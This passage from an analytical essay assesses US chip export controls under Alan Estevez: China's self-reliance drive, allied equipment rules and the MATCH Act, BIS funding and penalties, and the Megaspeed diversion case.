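Estevez replied that he believed President Xi. China had announced its intentions in 2015 with Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace foreign technology in a range of sectors, and it was "doing what they want to do". He cited cars as another example, and Allen added that China's electric car industry had advanced without any American export controls. Estevez conceded that the controls probably irked Chinese leaders and confirmed their belief that they were right to pursue the plan. But he said he had seen no sign in the intelligence he was reading that the controls were "expediting that path", and that some, like the listing of toolmakers, made it harder.

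The dates support him on the government's intentions. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) makes the same argument, that Xi's policy of self-reliance is long-standing party doctrine and no response to the chip controls. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and added a second fund of about 204 billion in 2019, three years before Estevez's first rule. The third, in 2024, had 344 billion. That is a bigger increase than the one before, so the controls may have raised the spending somewhat, but the trend was already steeply upward. (The second fund also came after Washington's first restrictions on Huawei, so it isn't perfectly clean evidence either.)

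His reply works less well for companies. Whatever Xi wanted, Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software while they could get them, and domestic chipmakers had trouble finding customers until the controls pushed buyers towards them. Sales at Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose nearly 2,000 per cent in a year to $184 million in the first half of 2026. Hart attributes the rise to Chinese technology companies redirecting their orders after the controls tightened. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, gives both geopolitics and China's own policy of self-reliance as reasons for Nvidia's retreat. The comparison with electric cars shows that China can build an industry without being provoked, but it doesn't show that provocation makes no difference.

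Equipment matters more than sales in the long run, and the evidence on it is mixed. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cites an analysis which found that China's toolmakers were more mature than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier. He argues that China has met each tightening of the controls with more state investment. But he also puts its self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment at 13.6 per cent in 2024, against a target of 50 per cent. China therefore still depends heavily on foreign machines, and it would have been trying to reach that target even without the controls. On balance, the controls seem to have created a protected market for Chinese chips sooner than China would have managed alone, while making it harder for Chinese factories to supply that market.

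Estevez never claimed that this could last. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report published in September, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. The two differ mostly in emphasis, with Wessner concentrating on the limits and costs of the controls and Estevez on the time they gain.

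### Allies and the MATCH Act

The equipment controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, since a Chinese factory that can't buy an American machine may be able to buy a Dutch or Japanese one. Estevez spent much of his time in office traveling to negotiate with their governments. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the first Dutch ones that September, so Chinese factories had most of a year to stock up. BIS's December 2024 rule applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

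Estevez thinks the delay was worth it. Allied governments have other business with Washington, and he told The Wire China that he had to consider how hard he could push "without breaking something else, somewhere else". The threat of the foreign direct product rule helped him, because the other governments knew he could use it. He said that imposing it on everyone "takes away that negotiating capability". He also believed that a government would enforce controls it had agreed to for its own security reasons.

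Negotiations with allies left some gaps in the controls. The Wire China's interviewer pointed out that American companies may not service restricted machines in China, while Dutch and Japanese companies may. Estevez replied that he had achieved "close to parity", that the allies had restricted major repairs, and that Chinese engineers could do routine servicing themselves. He also saw some value in letting the manufacturers monitor their machines. This is a reasonable trade, although the visits that let ASML see how a factory uses its machines also help keep them running.

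The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close such gaps by law. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt restrictions on equipment and servicing comparable to the American ones. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The bill has support from both parties. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported it and two related bills by arguing that China should get neither the chips nor the machines for making them, and that every chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. The state of SMIC gives this argument some force, because if manufacturing capacity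 limits China's supply of AI chips, every machine that ASML or Tokyo Electron sells or repairs there could help China make more.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objects to the bill on sovereignty grounds and says it goes too far because it covers technology that can't make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch, and that the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has a stake because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

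Their concern about scope has a precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War body COCOM, found that its controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. Multi-patterning makes expansion hard to avoid, because a DUV machine that can make AI chips can also make many ordinary ones.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal. Negotiators had softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so. That would leave officials something to bargain with, though the 150-day deadline would still take away much of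 the discretion that Estevez valued.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced that he would appeal directly to Congress over the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament that if the act passes, he will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it, as Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

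## Smuggling, penalties and the means of enforcement

Estevez told CSIS that export enforcement used to mean stopping a big item from leaving the United States. But a restricted AI chip may never enter the country. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, another company builds it into a server elsewhere in Asia, and a buyer in a third country takes delivery, often without needing a licence. The offence occurs when that buyer or one of its customers later passes the server on to China. No American official has seen the goods by then, and Estevez said they are easier to hide than a large machine tool.

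Smugglers also work faster than BIS. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a CSIS report that Allen and Reinsch presented with Estevez in December 2022, cites former officials who say that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while exposing one may take years. BIS needs weeks or months to assemble the evidence for an Entity List entry, after which the smuggler can register another company. The Commerce Department's trade data covers only direct exports from the United States, so it misses the later shipments in which diversion happens.

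### Money, staff and computers

Estevez complained mainly that BIS's budget had stayed flat since 2010, apart from funds for a new office that polices imported technology such as connected cars. He said that licence work had at least doubled over the same period, while the number of staff hadn't grown. To find out which licences BIS had given to a company on the Entity List, somebody had to search the records by hand.

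The figures mostly support what he said. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), published four weeks before the session by Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the core budget had been flat after inflation, so it did rise in cash terms. The total was $191 million, less than the price of two fighter jets. Licence applications rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. But BIS had already processed 41,446 in fiscal 2021, according to the 2022 CSIS report, so the doubling came before Estevez's chip rules. BIS expected those rules to add only about 1,600 a year. They probably burdened the staff more by complicating each application, which Estevez also mentioned.

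Allen said it "feels like" Russian and Chinese smugglers had each increased their budgets tenfold while BIS's stayed the same. He was speaking figuratively; his 2022 report says there is "no realistic way to reliably measure" how much the two countries spend on evasion, though it predicts that the spending will rise steeply.

BIS's computers were about as bad as Estevez claimed. CSIS had interviewed more than 50 people in 2022, and several described a trade database so unreliable that running the same search twice could return different records. Analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. CSIS recommended an extra $44.6 million a year, including $25 million for technology and $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement staff. The report's funders were Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Accrete AI, which sells data-analysis software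 and could have profited from the main recommendation.

Senate staff found support for CSIS's diagnosis when BIS demonstrated its systems to them in August 2024. The core systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and could miss a company that was in the database if they typed "Inc." instead of "Incorporated". Investigators couldn't search the text of documents in their own case files. According to its *Transforming the Bureau of Industry and Security*, BIS did automate one job under Estevez, which was checking the foreign companies on licence applications against intelligence records.

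Enforcement also requires inspecting the goods in person. In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers, stationed in nine countries, to carry out these end-use checks. About a quarter of all checks found a violation or left BIS unable to tell whether there was one. In countries outside the officers' territories, BIS could carry out checks only every two or three years.

In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, Allen put BIS's total staff at fewer than 600 that year. The number has probably fallen since, as Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that many people had left after cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. He said that about 175 agents were too few to stop smuggling through third countries. When the interviewer noted that BIS had only two enforcement officers in mainland China, Estevez agreed that this was "certainly not enough"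 but thought mainland China was the wrong place to concentrate, because BIS has to stop the chips before they arrive.

More money would fix only part of what the Senate staff criticised. They called enforcement "inadequate at every level" and blamed BIS as well as Congress. BIS could have set requirements for chip companies' compliance programmes, but it believed voluntary cooperation worked better. It reviewed only four such programmes in the semiconductor industry between fiscal 2022 and May 2024. It had never penalised a company for proceeding with a transaction despite an "awareness of a high probability" of a violation, which the regulations count as knowledge. Estevez mentioned none of this at CSIS. The Senate inquiry was mainly about ordinary chips in Russian weapons, which are much harder to trace than AI servers, so some of its criticism applies less to the trade with China.

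### How BIS sets a penalty

Allen also challenged Estevez about fines, saying they appeared to be "a tiny fraction of the actual sales". Estevez answered that BIS first considers whether it has a criminal case. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, which require proof that the company broke the rules knowingly and wilfully. Otherwise BIS can impose a civil penalty itself, even if the company didn't know it was breaking the rules. The law caps the penalty, and for large sales the cap is twice their value. BIS is more lenient with companies that report themselves. It also has to decide whether a bigger fine is worth a court case, since a company can refuse to settle.

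Estevez's example was Seagate, an American maker of hard drives. BIS (2023) fined it $300 million for supplying Huawei with about 7.4 million drives between August 2020 and September 2021, in breach of the foreign direct product rule. Seagate's only two competitors had publicly stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue and extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit. Estevez thought the settlement "pretty good" and said that BIS had started at a higher figure.

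The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, so the fine came to 27 per cent of the sales and about 14 per cent of the legal maximum. That is more than a tiny fraction, but Allen still has a point. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the drives. A fine of exactly twice the profit will deter a company only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is at least one in two. At one in four, it could expect to make four such deals, be fined for one of them, and keep half of the total profit. Seagate had announced its intentions, so BIS could hardly miss the sales, but a company selling through intermediaries would expect a lower chance of getting caught.

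Seagate also had to accept audits and a suspended denial order. If BIS activated the order, Seagate would lose its export privileges, which for a global manufacturer would be much worse than the fine.

Estevez's successor has since imposed a much heavier penalty relative to sales. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking machines to a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to BIS (2026). The customer was SMIC, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Applied Materials had sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly before they went to China. The fine was the legal maximum, and the same rate would have cost Seagate $2.2 billion. If a quarter of the revenue was profit, a fine at that rate would deter a company that thought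 it had only a one-in-eight chance of being caught.

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations of Applied Materials without action, according to Tom's Hardware. The penalty also came late, about four years after the shipments of 2021 and 2022. Still, it is a better answer to Allen's challenge than the one Estevez gave. Estevez's enforcement chief had said in January 2024 that BIS was about to announce larger fines, but the Senate staff found that it had announced none by that December.

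Fines work on companies with something to lose in the United States but do little to a shell company that can close overnight, so the government relies more on criminal charges against smugglers. A joint strike force that BIS and the Justice Department set up under Estevez had publicly brought charges in 26 cases by the time he left.

### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case of diversion concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. BIS began investigating it in 2024, while Estevez was in charge. The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed this in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). They also confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation, but had announced no charges by the start of December.

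Two dates from 2025 are also fairly certain. According to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), the government's timeline shows that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities give the same date.

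How the case reached the Justice Department is less certain. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about the case in August 2025, saying Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The BIS officials declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year BIS paused its work.

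The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, suggests that the lawyer's approach caused the pause. But the Times's sources also said that BIS paused at the Justice Department's request, which would be normal if prosecutors were taking over. The approach may have been improper, but there's no public evidence that it stopped the investigation. Separately, Singapore's government complains that it asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

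The affair reached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. US officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. On 8 November the New York Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that a classified memo said Huang had been "in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". The government hasn't released the memo. Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November, and Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board voted unanimously and said information from the US government had left it confident he posed no security risk. Huang was chief executive again when two House committees questioned him on 1 December.

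In his prepared statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. He also said he did not believe he had ever given the Megaspeed executive confidential information. After the 11-hour closed-door interview, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Meeks described this as a change from Huang's earlier denials, but it isn't an admission about Megaspeed. The committee's Republicans said Huang couldn't recall or didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made.

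Nvidia's defence is that nobody told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. The company wasn't on the Entity List, and Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia describes its June 2025 block as voluntary. If this is right, it helps Nvidia a good deal, because a sale to an ordinary Singaporean company didn't normally need a licence. But under the regulations, a company's "willful avoidance of facts" is also evidence of knowledge. The request for records in May 2025 was a warning, and Nvidia acted within about a month. The important question is what Nvidia had noticed before then, while it was still selling.

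Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted Huang's testimony about the block. Huang told the committees that he hadn't known about it until "quite a bit later". Teter said under oath the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). The contradiction damages Huang's credibility, but it concerns a decision to stop selling, so it provides little evidence about whether the earlier sales were legal.

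Members of both parties now want to know why the government didn't warn Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, and Senator Tim Scott has asked Lutnick for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The question applies to Estevez's last months too, though BIS may have had little evidence by then, and a listing would have alerted the people the agency was investigating. In 2022, someone from the industry told CSIS that the government must say whom it doesn't want companies to supply and "can't just ask us to know that".

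### Remote access and the scale of smuggling

Because Megaspeed is a cloud company, Chinese developers could have rented its chips without the chips going to China. Export controls apply to shipments, so such rentals were generally legal before November 2026. Estevez told The Wire China that remote access was "a riskier issue" than smuggling and that the government needed to close the gap.

With a rule on 16 November 2026, BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. In May it had issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which the chip controls cover wherever they are. The AI diffusion rule would have dealt with remote access earlier, at least for large buyers. A control on renting has some practical advantages, because the chips stay in one place and an operator can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a smuggled chip is gone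 for good. But the operator has to know who its customer really is, and a shell company can rent computing power as easily as it can buy a server.

Estevez doubted that smuggling could supply the number of chips China needs. He called it "a little drip here, a little drip there" that wouldn't break the wall. The available estimates are rough, but they suggest that smuggling is larger than he described. Allen's 2024 essay cites a report by The Information of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, $800 million would buy 20,000 to 27,000 chips, at least ten times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is 70% of the 200,000 Ascend chips that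 Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were better than Huawei's.

Estevez's description is fair at the bottom of the CNAS range, but at the middle estimate smuggling was one of China's main sources of advanced chips. He may still be right that smuggling can't support the largest training runs, because the leading American developers use clusters of 100,000 chips or more and smuggled chips arrive in batches for many buyers.

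His ranking of the two risks is also plausible, although he gave no figures for remote access. A company that rents computing power gets a large working cluster with maintenance included, and until November 2026 it faced little legal risk. The new rule's effect depends on whether BIS can identify the Chinese customers behind foreign accounts with no more agents than it has for smuggling.
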